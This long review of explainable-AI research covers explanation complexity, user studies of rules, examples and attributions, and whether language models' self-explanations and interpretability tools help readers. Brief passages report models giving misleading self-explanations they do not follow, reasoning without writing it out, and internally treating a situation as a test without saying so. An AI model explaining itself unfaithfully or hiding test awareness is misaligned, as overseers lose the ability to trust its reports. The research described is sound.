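Counting only a tree's questions can make a summary look simpler than it is. On 23 of the 28 real datasets with numerical outcomes, the summary that matched the full model most closely was a short tree that ended in a separate linear formula for each group of cases. Mairhöfer and colleagues counted the tree's questions but not the weights in its formulas. Eight weights were too many for people predicting apartment prices, so the uncounted weights could be harder for readers than the questions. The researchers didn't test any of the summaries on people.

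A large model doesn't always need a large explanation either. Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection*, trained decision trees to recognise attacks on computer networks. They grouped similar kinds of traffic and trained a separate tree for each group, but some of the trees still had hundreds of thousands of nodes, which are a tree's questions and end points. They then cut the trees down:

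- On one dataset, the result was 293 times smaller, with 122 nodes, and classified traffic just as well.
- On another, it was up to 4,500 times smaller, with 177 nodes, and had the same overall accuracy. But it did worse on a score that gives more weight to rare classes, because the cuts had removed some rare kinds of attack.

A developer can replace the original with the smaller tree, which then describes the model in use exactly. If the developer keeps the original and uses the smaller tree only to summarize it, the smaller tree's accuracy doesn't show how often the two agree.

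Average scores can also mislead. In the second dataset, over 95 percent of the traffic was harmless, so the one-line summary "all traffic is harmless" would be right more than 95 percent of the time, but it would not help someone looking for attacks.

Even the tree with 122 nodes may be large for a reader. It would have about 60 end points if each question had two answers, while the largest tree that Piltaver and colleagues tested had 11.

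Summaries may also stop helping below some minimum fidelity. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people did little better than guessing once heatmaps were only 70 percent correct, but that figure doesn't necessarily apply to rules or trees.

### Asking questions instead of reading everything

People don't have to read a whole explanation to use it. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that answers questions about a decision tree, including questions that don't specify every feature. In one example, a tree predicts whether a cup of water in a heated room will be liquid. If the room starts at −10 degrees, the tool works out that the water will be liquid as long as the heater adds more than 10 and less than 110 degrees.

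An applicant with one missed payment and three years in the job could similarly ask what income they would need to get the loan. Under the loan formula, the answer is 48 thousand or more. The answer would be just as short if it came from a tree with a thousand end points. If the tree is a surrogate, however, the answer is reliable only to the extent that the tree matches the model it approximates.

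State and colleagues demonstrate the tool with worked examples and compare it with other software, but this doesn't show how well people would understand its answers. People would also learn only about what they thought to ask. For example, an auditor who asked only how the lender's changed model treats applicants with at least two years in the job would not find out that missed payments count twice as much against everyone else.

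Giving a simple summary first and letting people open the details can also shorten the reading. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, hiding a model's weights until someone asks for them, so that the numbers don't distract people from unusual cases.

A developer can also divide a global explanation into parts that each cover one group of cases, like the separate weights for small and large houses in the experiment by Bo and colleagues. Together the parts cover every house, but someone asking about one house needs only the part that applies to it.

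### Is there a single threshold?

No single limit on complexity fits these results. Eight weights were too many for people estimating prices, but people could use ten rules when they could look them up and take their time. People might manage a tree with a thousand end points if they only had to follow one path through it, although these experiments didn't test that. A limit based on Miller's seven items would be too high for some of these tasks and far too low for others.

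The experiments also can't show whether any one task has a sharp threshold. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had a suitable baseline but tested only two sizes. Lage and colleagues tested three lengths of rule set but had no group that saw only the model's outputs. In the range they tested, people took more time with longer rule sets but showed no sign of suddenly failing at some length. A better experiment would keep fidelity constant, vary the length from a few rules to several hundred, and test people both with the explanation in view and from memory.

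The result for eight weights shows that a completely accurate global explanation can be useless, or slightly worse than useless, for people who have already seen some of the model's outputs. But it doesn't show that the model was too complex to explain, because for typical apartments the formula with two weights gave the same rounded prices, and people could use it.

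## Does the best form depend on the reader and the task?

In the apartment experiments, people who saw two weights predicted the model's prices best, but in some versions they corrected less of its worst mistake. An explanation that suits one task can be a poor choice for another, and at least three tasks are worth separating. For applicant C, who scores 19, they are:

- Understanding the model: will it approve the loan?
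- Deciding well with its help: will C repay?
- Finding its faults: is the model wrong about C, or about a whole group of applicants like C?

People can make better decisions without understanding the model any better. Suppose a loan officer correctly judges whether 65 of 100 applicants will repay, and the lender's model is right about 80. An explanation that persuades the officer to always copy the model raises the officer's score from 65 to 80. To score more than 80, the officer has to find some of the model's 20 mistakes and overrule them. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model do better together than either does alone.

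Of the 97 papers in the survey by Rong and colleagues, 25 tested whether people could demonstrate their understanding of a model, 20 tested decisions made with an AI's help and 15 tested whether people could detect undesirable behaviour such as discrimination. Only one paper tested all three.

### Rules and examples in a diabetes adviser

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested understanding and decisions in separate experiments. They invented a system that advises people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual, and asked healthy people to imagine being patients. Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep and temperature.

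One group saw rules that gave the point at which the advice would change. For example, the system might advise a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, but would advise a normal dose if it were above 30. Another saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been correct and one in which different advice had been. A third got no explanation. Both kinds of explanation were local, and the researchers wrote them by hand.

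In the first experiment, 45 people studied 18 situations with the system's advice. They then saw 30 new situations without explanations, predicted the advice and named the factor that decided it. People who had studied rules named the deciding factor significantly more often than either other group. But neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions (p = .264).

Common sense may have left little to learn, because people without explanations already named nearly 70 percent of the deciding factors, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. Participants also said the explanations were hard to apply to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held. The rules made people feel better informed than no explanation did, but across all participants, self-rated understanding had almost no correlation with correct predictions (−.007).

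In the second experiment, another 45 people chose the dose themselves. The system was right two-thirds of the time, and its mistakes came from slightly wrong cut-offs. For example, temperatures above 26 degrees required a higher dose, but the system adjusted for heat only above 31. People practised with feedback on their decisions, then made 30 more while they could see the system's advice and explanations.

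People followed the advice significantly more often with rules or examples than without an explanation, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions (p = .192). The slight improvement may not reflect learning. The advice was right two-thirds of the time, so someone who had been overruling it at random would, on average, make better decisions just by following it more often. However, with only 15 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

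### When do people overrule an AI?

Examples improved decisions in a study by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Half of the 26 participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from short biographies. Everyone first judged 16 cases without the AI, then judged them again with its predictions while thinking aloud. In the second round, they saw LIME attributions for half of the cases and the two most similar training cases for the other half, with the AI's prediction and the true label for each training case.

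The researchers chose cases so that the AI was right 62.5 percent of the time. With examples, people were right about 71 percent of the time in both tasks, compared with 60 or 61 percent when working alone, so they achieved complementary performance. With attributions, they were right 60.6 percent of the time about incomes and 64.4 percent about professions.

The researchers' counts for the two tasks add up to these results:

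| Share of decisions that were correct | Alone | With the AI and an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, AI right | 73% | 88% |
| Attributions, AI wrong | 40% | 21% |
| Examples, AI right | 68% | 88% |
| Examples, AI wrong | 49% | 44% |

People did equally well with attributions and examples when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people shown attributions often gave up their own correct answers, while those shown examples mostly kept theirs.

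Participants had three main reasons for overruling the AI:

- They already had a strong opinion about the answer. One person thought truck drivers earn good money and ignored the AI's prediction about one.
- They disagreed with how the AI seemed to use the features, for example because they thought age should count for more than education.
- They saw signs that the AI was unreliable, such as a wrong prediction for a similar case.

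Attributions seemed to make it harder for people to form their own opinions. One participant said the coloured words in the biographies made them "think less", and another scanned the colours instead of reading the text. In the income task, people who were shown attributions switched from a correct answer to a wrong prediction eight times, and in five of those cases they said they had no strong opinion of their own.

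The examples probably helped mainly because they came with true labels. People made 78 decisions with examples when the AI was wrong. In 23 of these, the AI had also been wrong about both similar cases, and people decided correctly in 20 of the 23. In the other 55, they were correct only 14 times, or 25 percent, close to the 21 percent for attributions. The AI never got both examples wrong when its prediction was right, so getting both wrong was a reliable sign that its prediction was wrong too.

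A lender that showed similar applicants without saying who had repaid would not give this warning. It also couldn't give one for people it had refused, since they never had a loan to repay.

Eleven people preferred attributions, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred attributions made better decisions with examples.

The study was small, and Chen, Liao and colleagues describe its statistics as exploratory. Most participants had often used machine learning tools or considered themselves experts, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. Nobody saw the AI's predictions without an explanation, so part of the drop from 40 to 21 percent could come from seeing a wrong prediction rather than from the explanation shown with it.

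### Can an explanation show that the model is wrong?

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that people need some knowledge of their own to learn certain things from an explanation. Suppose a developer makes an explanation from the model alone, as LIME and SHAP do. If people can't see the model's output, the explanation can help them predict it, because both come from the model. But the researchers prove that once people can see the output, the explanation can't help them judge the true label or the model's error unless they know something about the task. The reasoning goes like this:

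1. The model has already given its best prediction of the true label.
2. The explanation comes from the same model, so it adds no further evidence about the true label.
3. Someone who knows nothing about the task has no other evidence to compare it with, so their best choice is to accept the prediction, whatever the explanation.

The researchers give the example of an alien who can't understand human language and has to sort articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string of letters with sport, which helps it predict the model's output for other articles, but it can't tell whether the link makes sense.

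A loan officer can use such an explanation because they know something about loans. They might object that the model uses a feature that shouldn't matter, such as postcode, or that it uses a relevant feature the wrong way round, for example by lowering the score for a higher income.

Explanations can also teach people something new about the task. In one dataset of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" is a sign that a review is fake, partly because the writers of the fake reviews were all asked to write about Chicago hotels, and partly because people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who works out the second reason has learned something about fake reviews in general.

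The proof doesn't cover explanations that include information from outside the model, such as the true labels in the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues. Those labels could have been a warning even to someone who knew nothing about incomes. Chen, Feng and colleagues recommend adding such information, for example how often the model is right when it relies on the word "Chicago".

Attributions may also help people spot doubtful predictions without knowing the subject. In the study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, the AI was wrong in 41 of the 64 decisions in which the attributions for and against its prediction nearly cancelled out, compared with 37 of the other 144. Few participants noticed these near ties as a sign of error. The researchers had deliberately included many wrong predictions, so in ordinary use the AI might still be right in most near ties. People would then know when to get a second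 opinion, but not which answer was correct.

### Testing the role of intuition

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an online experiment, which they acknowledge doesn't directly test the proof. They showed 242 people profiles giving a person's age and education, along with a prediction, presented as an AI's, of whether the person earned more than $50,000. A highlight marked the feature that supposedly mattered more to the prediction. The researchers chose the predictions and highlights themselves. For 106 participants, they replaced "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", so that people could make little use of their intuitions about income.

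Participants who did not see the real names agreed with the AI 70.64 percent of the time, compared with 54.32 percent for those who did. Half of the predictions went against common sense, so 54 percent is roughly what we would expect from people who mostly followed their own judgment.

The researchers then looked at 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. These people would expect a high income for someone of 25 with a master's degree. Their agreement depended on both the prediction and the highlight:

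| AI's prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| As people expected | Education | 90.71% |
| As people expected | Age | 83.57% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.00% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.14% |

People were significantly more likely to accept the same prediction when the explanation fitted their beliefs. But what the explanation highlighted changed agreement by only 7 percentage points, while the prediction itself changed it by about 60. The profiles had no correct answers, so the experiment could not test whether people's intuitions lead to better decisions.

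### Do experts and beginners need different explanations?

Direct evidence is limited, but it suggests that experts gain more from attributions and beginners more from examples. One might expect the opposite, since experts can interpret examples for themselves and attributions show beginners what matters.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin that compared feature importance, attributions, similar cases and counterfactual examples in a task of predicting whether defendants will reoffend. For people who knew something about the subject, attributions did best on a combination of understanding, awareness of the model's uncertainty and appropriate trust.

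Chen, Liao and colleagues argue that examples suit people who know little about the subject, because a wrong prediction for a similar case is easy to notice. In their study, the accuracy of the five people who did worst alone rose from 43.8 percent to 52.5 percent with examples. However, people chosen for a low score tend to do better the next time anyway, and these five would have scored 62.5 percent by copying the AI.

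Examples can also make people too trusting. Cau and Spano cite a stock-trading study in which a confident but wrong AI misled people more often when its advice was explained with examples than with attributions or rules. The choice of examples may explain some of these differences. According to Chen, Liao and colleagues, Wang and Yin showed only cases that the model had classified correctly, so people couldn't learn about its mistakes from the examples.

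In medicine, most research on expertise concerns AI help in general. A review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found nine studies in which experts and non-experts gained about equally, six in which non-experts gained more and two in which experts gained more. In four studies, experts followed an AI's recommendations less often than novices, but seven showed no clear relationship between expertise and following the recommendations.

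*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* tested the effect of adding marks to the X-ray when doctors received correct advice. The marks improved the average performance of doctors who weren't radiologists by 5.66 percent (p = .042) and that of radiologists by 3.41 percent (p = .120). Only the first gain was significant, but the gains are too similar to show that the marks helped one group more. The study didn't compare the marks with examples or rules.

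A reader can know machine learning without knowing the subject a model is applied to, or the reverse. A developer who reads SHAP charts every day may not know what a healthy lung looks like. Experts on neural networks did no better than other people in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues on what network units respond to. By contrast, the developers in the study by Okeson and colleagues needed some medical knowledge to spot the implausible blood pressure readings.

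### Do explanations improve decisions on average?

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks. People made better decisions with an AI and explanations than with no help (4,589 participants), but explanations added only a small gain over the AI's predictions alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

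Haag found no significant difference in performance between attributions, counterfactual examples and other examples. The form could still matter for particular tasks, because one that helps in one task and hurts in another could have no effect on average. Haag's categories are also broad. The attribution category includes both local attributions and global importance scores, and the counterfactual category includes Anchor rules, so the analysis can't show whether global or local explanations lead to better decisions.

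*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a similar pattern in a single experiment with 121 people. Some saw attributions, some saw examples and others saw only information about the AI's performance. The type of information made little difference. With the AI's help, people in all three groups correctly identified between 60 and 62 percent of the patients who had strep throat, compared with 10 percent when they used a standard clinical rule.

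People may also fail to use all the information an explanation provides. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments, one on spotting deceptive text and one on judging whether reviews were positive. It estimates that explanations could improve people's accuracy by roughly 10 and 15 percent over the AI's prediction alone if they helped people make full use of the information in each case. All three explanations in the deception experiment did reliably improve decisions.

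Telling people whether their decisions were correct may help them use explanations better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave this feedback during the main task, on topics from reoffending to baggage screening. Only some of them included explanations, so there is little evidence on how feedback and explanations work together.

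Developers can also adapt an explanation to what the reader probably believes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests explanations that cover only the differences between the AI's suggestion and the answer a person would probably give. If most loan officers would approve applicant C because of the 50 thousand income, such an explanation would focus on the missed payment and the short time in the job. The study found that these explanations can improve people's own decision-making skills. An earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina found no such improvement from an AI's recommendations with ordinary explanations.

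### Looking for faults

The best way to look for faults depends on whether someone is checking one prediction or the whole model. For single predictions, Ford and Keane found that typical examples of the predicted class helped people notice mistakes more than the closest examples did. People could do this in an unfamiliar script because they only had to see that a digit looked unlike the others. This would be harder with loan applications, where two applicants can look alike on paper but only one repays.

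A fault that affects many cases may not show up in any one explanation, just as applicant A's attribution didn't reveal the higher penalty. An auditor would need a global explanation or many local ones. Wilhelm and Zweig showed that even a global surrogate can hide discrimination.

Finding a fault also requires knowing what the model should do. Heatmaps helped people learn that a model used snow to tell wolves from huskies, but only someone who knows that a husky can stand in snow would see this as a problem. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest this is why explanations have helped developers fix models. Developers often know the correct answers, so they can use what they learn about the model to understand its mistakes.

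### Which form for which reader?

The table below lists the best-supported form for each combination of reader and question. Most rows are based on one or two studies that compared only a few forms, so another form could be better.

| Reader | Question | Form with the best evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone without special training | What will the model predict? | A formula with two weights | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues |
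| Someone without special training | What should I decide? | No form clearly better | Haag |
| Someone without special training | Is this prediction wrong? | Typical examples of the predicted class | Ford and Keane |
| Rejected applicant | What would I have to change? | Counterfactual ranges | VanNostrand and colleagues |
| Someone who knows the subject | What will the model predict? | Attributions, on weak evidence | Wang and Yin |
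| Someone who knows the subject | What should I decide? | No good evidence | None |
| Someone who knows the subject | Is this prediction wrong? | No good evidence | None |
| Someone trained in machine learning | What patterns does the model follow? | Rules that apply independently | Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec |
| Someone trained in machine learning | What should I decide? | Similar cases with their true labels | Chen, Liao and colleagues |
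| Someone trained in machine learning | What is wrong with the model or its data? | Several feature rankings, without a controlled test | Okeson and colleagues |
| Auditor | Does the model discriminate? | No good evidence | None |

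## What changes when the model is a large language model?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and answers in words, so people can ask it to explain itself. In 2026, researchers tested whether these self-explanations help readers predict what a model will do next. Other language models predicted better after reading them, but people hardly improved, even though they became much more confident.

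### The same forms in a language model

Suppose the lender gives applicant A's record to a language model as a written description, and the model answers "refuse". The lender could explain the answer in several ways:

- A word or sentence attribution is local. Software leaves out parts of the description, runs the model again and records how much the answer changes.
- A self-explanation is also local. The model either gives a reason after its answer, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation, or reasons step by step before answering, which they call a chain of thought.
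- Influential training texts are examples. The lender would look for the texts whose presence in the training data changed the answer most, much as it could look for influential past borrowers.
- A catalogue of internal features is global. It lists the patterns that parts of the network respond to. A general description of behaviour, such as "usually refuses people with recent missed payments", is global too.

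A self-explanation can cover more than the case it explains. If the model wrote that a missed payment counts double for anyone new to their job, a reader could apply that rule to applicant D, which they couldn't do with A's attribution. However, a self-explanation is just more text from the model, and the model may not follow the rule it wrote. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore distinguishes between how understandable an explanation seems, how closely it reflects the model's computation, and whether it helps people reach a goal.

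### Do self-explanations help people?

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used yes-or-no questions that need some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". Participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed version. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often.

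The researchers changed each of 50 questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote one new version, and the other four versions followed fixed rules.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 wrote a new question | 56% | 54% |
| GPT-4 wrote a new question | 46% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 wrote a new question | 58% | 58% |
| An "if" clause reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
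| A similar or broader term replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Background facts came first | 76% | 82% |
| A word such as "all" became stronger or weaker | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, but people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The type of change to the question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. When the new question reversed an assumption, people did worse than random guessing, whether or not they saw GPT-4's reasons.

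Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. They did well when the explanation included a criterion that also applied to the new question, but struggled when the new question introduced a condition that the explanation didn't cover. One person had read that something was possible "if all conditions align" and couldn't predict the model's answer once the conditions changed. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and Hong and Roth give an example of one that distracted a participant. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, the participant assumed the model's answer would be that police work is dangerous.

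GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the sample was small, so newer models might explain themselves more usefully.

### Why language models seemed to gain so much more

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as stand-ins. Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4.1. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average for GPT-3.5 Turbo and about 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with 2 for people.

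But the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people had to guess every time. Overall accuracy for the language models was therefore:

accuracy = share of questions attempted × accuracy on those questions

In one condition, GPT-3.5 Turbo read GPT-4's chains of thought and predicted its answers to questions that GPT-4 had written:

- Without explanations: 56.6% × 84.3% ≈ 48%
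- With explanations: 91.4% × 88.2% ≈ 81%

If accuracy on attempted questions had stayed at 84.3 percent, overall accuracy would still have risen to 77 percent, so about 29 of the 33 points gained came from attempting more questions. The explanations mostly led this reader to answer more often. It would have scored much higher without them if it had been required to guess instead of skipping questions.

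More usefully, explanations also made the stand-in readers less likely to assume that GPT-4 would repeat its original answer, as they often did without explanations. The drop was larger when the original answer was wrong, at between 20 and 30 percentage points on the questions that language models had written.

On questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, with or without explanations, compared with about 50 percent for coin flips. This is too little agreement to use the model to predict people's individual answers, even if its average accuracy is similar to theirs.

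### Testing many models at once

Using language models in place of human readers makes much larger studies possible. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested self-explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They used 7,000 pairs of cases, most of them written descriptions of people, such as patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave their job. The two cases in a pair came from real data and usually differed in one or two features. Five other language models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without seeing its explanation for the first.

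To compare models that are easy and hard to predict, the researchers divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised gain is the share of a reader's mistakes that an explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 percent, the normalised gain is 6 ÷ 20 = 30 percent. Explanations from every model produced normalised gains, ranging from 11 to 37 percent, or roughly 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

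Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would have helped just as much by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gains were 28 to 33 percent with these replacements and 30 to 36 percent with the original explanations. The self-explanations therefore contained a little information that other models couldn't supply, but most of the benefit came from information that any capable model could.

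Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would avoid taking action when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though a reader who believed its explanation would have predicted that it wouldn't.

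### Highlighted sentences or the model's own reasons?

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared self-explanations with attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5 mini tried to predict the model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of the model's answer to the first. The second answer could depend on a different sentence in the passage from the first.

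The attribution method changed parts of the passage to see which ones affected the answer, and a template turned the results into text, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". These are the gains over no explanation, averaged over the three models:

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 21.5 points |
| Most important sentence | 13.8 points |
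| Most important sentence, with its key words | 8.6 points |
| Reason given after the answer | 3.5 points |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 2.1 points |
| Most important word | −0.3 points |

Highlighting single words gave readers too little context. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim about a place called Rodney with evidence. A highlight on "Rodney" doesn't show that the model matched the name in the claim to the same name in the evidence. Having a language model reword the attributions into more fluent sentences didn't help either, and almost none of the benefit remained.

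Chains of thought could have taken the lead without describing the model well, because they contain a good deal of information about the passage, which helps predict any model that has read it. Llama 3's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predicting its own answers and by 18.2 points for predicting those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on which model produced the reasoning.

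Some reasoning also nearly revealed the answer. One question was about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, and the chain of thought already included the fact that the passage didn't mention such an office. GPT-5 mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

In a second automated test, Hong and Roth trained a smaller model to imitate the answers, with or without explanations in its training data. Chains of thought helped here too. But for attributions, the results of the two tests were only weakly related or even opposed. The ranking of attributions therefore depends on which test researchers choose, and whether people would agree with it is a separate question. Neither large comparison covered influential training texts, so they don't show whether examples would help.

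### Stand-in readers can ignore the explanation

A language model standing in for a human reader may not need the explanation to predict another model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026, tested this with text classifiers, such as ones that predict someone's profession from a biography or whether a film review is positive. Language models predicted the classifiers' outputs after reading attributions, written reasons or descriptions of the concepts the classifier used.

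As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier was wrong in half of the test cases, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 50 percent. Yet on several datasets, the language models scored above 70 percent when they saw only the task and the names of the classes. They hadn't seen a single output from the classifier. To reach 70 percent, a reader who gets all the correct outputs right must also predict 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes:

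0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The language models probably had difficulty with the same texts as the classifier. Adding examples and explanations changed their predictions only slightly. Their average score was the same whether an explanation listed words typical of dentists, such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", or words typical of non-dentists, such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Explicitly telling the language models to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. Explanations helped most on a difficult task that involved telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the language models did less well without explanations.

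One remedy is to hide the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", but an explanation can then score well just by revealing what Class 0 means. The researchers tested an "explanation" that only named the class, and it beat every real method, though it would tell a person nothing about why the classifier had chosen "surgeon". The paper recommends including such a baseline in every test with hidden names, and using more than one language model as the reader.

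People can also guess the true label, but a language model may know the task much better than the people it stands in for.

### Readable for whom?

Some researchers test explanations on language models instead of people because they want explanations that AI systems can understand. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) printed fitted models as text and asked GPT-4o questions about them, such as what a model would predict for a given input or which input would produce a given output. GPT-4o answered 69 percent of the questions correctly for ordinary linear regression and 66 percent for a small decision tree, but only 17 percent for TabPFN, an opaque model that made more accurate predictions.

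The researchers then had AI agents design new kinds of models, and rewarded the agents for accurate predictions and readability. One new model passed 80 percent of the tests. Singh and colleagues point out that summaries made for people, which often include charts, can be hard for an AI agent to read. Likewise, a model that an AI agent can read easily may be hard for people. Eight weights were too many for people estimating apartment prices, but not for a program that can do the arithmetic.

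Language models that stand in for human readers are therefore better for checking what an explanation contains than for showing what people would understand. If a model predicts better with an explanation that doesn't leak the answer, the explanation must contain something useful, but people may still miss it, forget it or apply it wrongly. If the model doesn't improve, it may already have been good at the task, and the explanation could still help someone who isn't. Only a study with people can settle either point. The one by Hong and Roth found a large rise in confidence but almost no rise in accuracy.

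### How close are researchers to a complete account?

For years, many researchers hoped to explain neural networks completely by working out what each part does and how the parts interact. A complete account would be the most detailed global explanation possible.

One obstacle was that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They could then describe each feature in words and build a catalogue of them.

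These catalogues left a lot out. To measure how much, researchers can replace part of a language model's activity with the autoencoder's version and see how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Replacing several layers at once could reduce it further. This is a problem of fidelity, separate from how much a reader can take in.

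In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are much easier to describe than they had seemed:

- Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that in one language model, roughly 90 percent of neurons' positive and negative responses have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, contrasts this with a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, which could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons. He calls his view a working hypothesis, and the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.
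- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. After reading a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at the same time in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

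The descriptions by Tigges and colleagues work best when a neuron responds strongly, much like the examples that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested for image networks. The reader was again a language model rather than a person. According to testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished models, although some of the work probably carries over.

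To understand the model, a reader with a description of every neuron would still need to know how the neurons combine, just as knowing that a lender considers income and missed payments isn't enough to predict its decision on applicant D.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

On December 3, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its main aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, present-day safety work increasingly needs interpretability, so the team now concentrates on work that could make AI safer within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

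Written reasoning may be becoming a worse guide to what models do. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and a chain of thought can't explain steps that the model doesn't write down. Chains of thought helped stand-in readers most in the June comparison, but that study used small, older models.

Another approach is to translate the model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do this, using two copies of the model:

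1. The first copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to recover the original numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the recovered numbers are close to the originals.

The description therefore has to contain information about the model's internal state. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, but they read like plausible explanations and became more informative during training. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

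Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, test and use methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Each translation of this activity describes the model's state at one moment, so it is a local explanation. It suits someone investigating why a model misbehaved in one case, but they would need many translations to learn how the model behaves in general.

### A limit on global explanations, or only their present cost?

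Anthropic's decision mainly reflects what safety work needs now. Nobody has a complete account of a large language model, so the decision doesn't show that people couldn't use one. The work on neurons suggests that producing one could become easier, especially now that AI agents can write the descriptions.

Even a perfect catalogue would be very long. Ten-word descriptions of a million neurons would total 10 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work.

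People wouldn't have to read a description of every neuron, since they could look up the ones they needed, much as a reader of a large decision tree can follow a single path. But predicting an answer could still require too many neurons at once. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activity at each step only slightly harmed the model they studied. If a million neurons were active, the remaining 7.8 percent would still be 78,000, too many for anyone to combine by hand.

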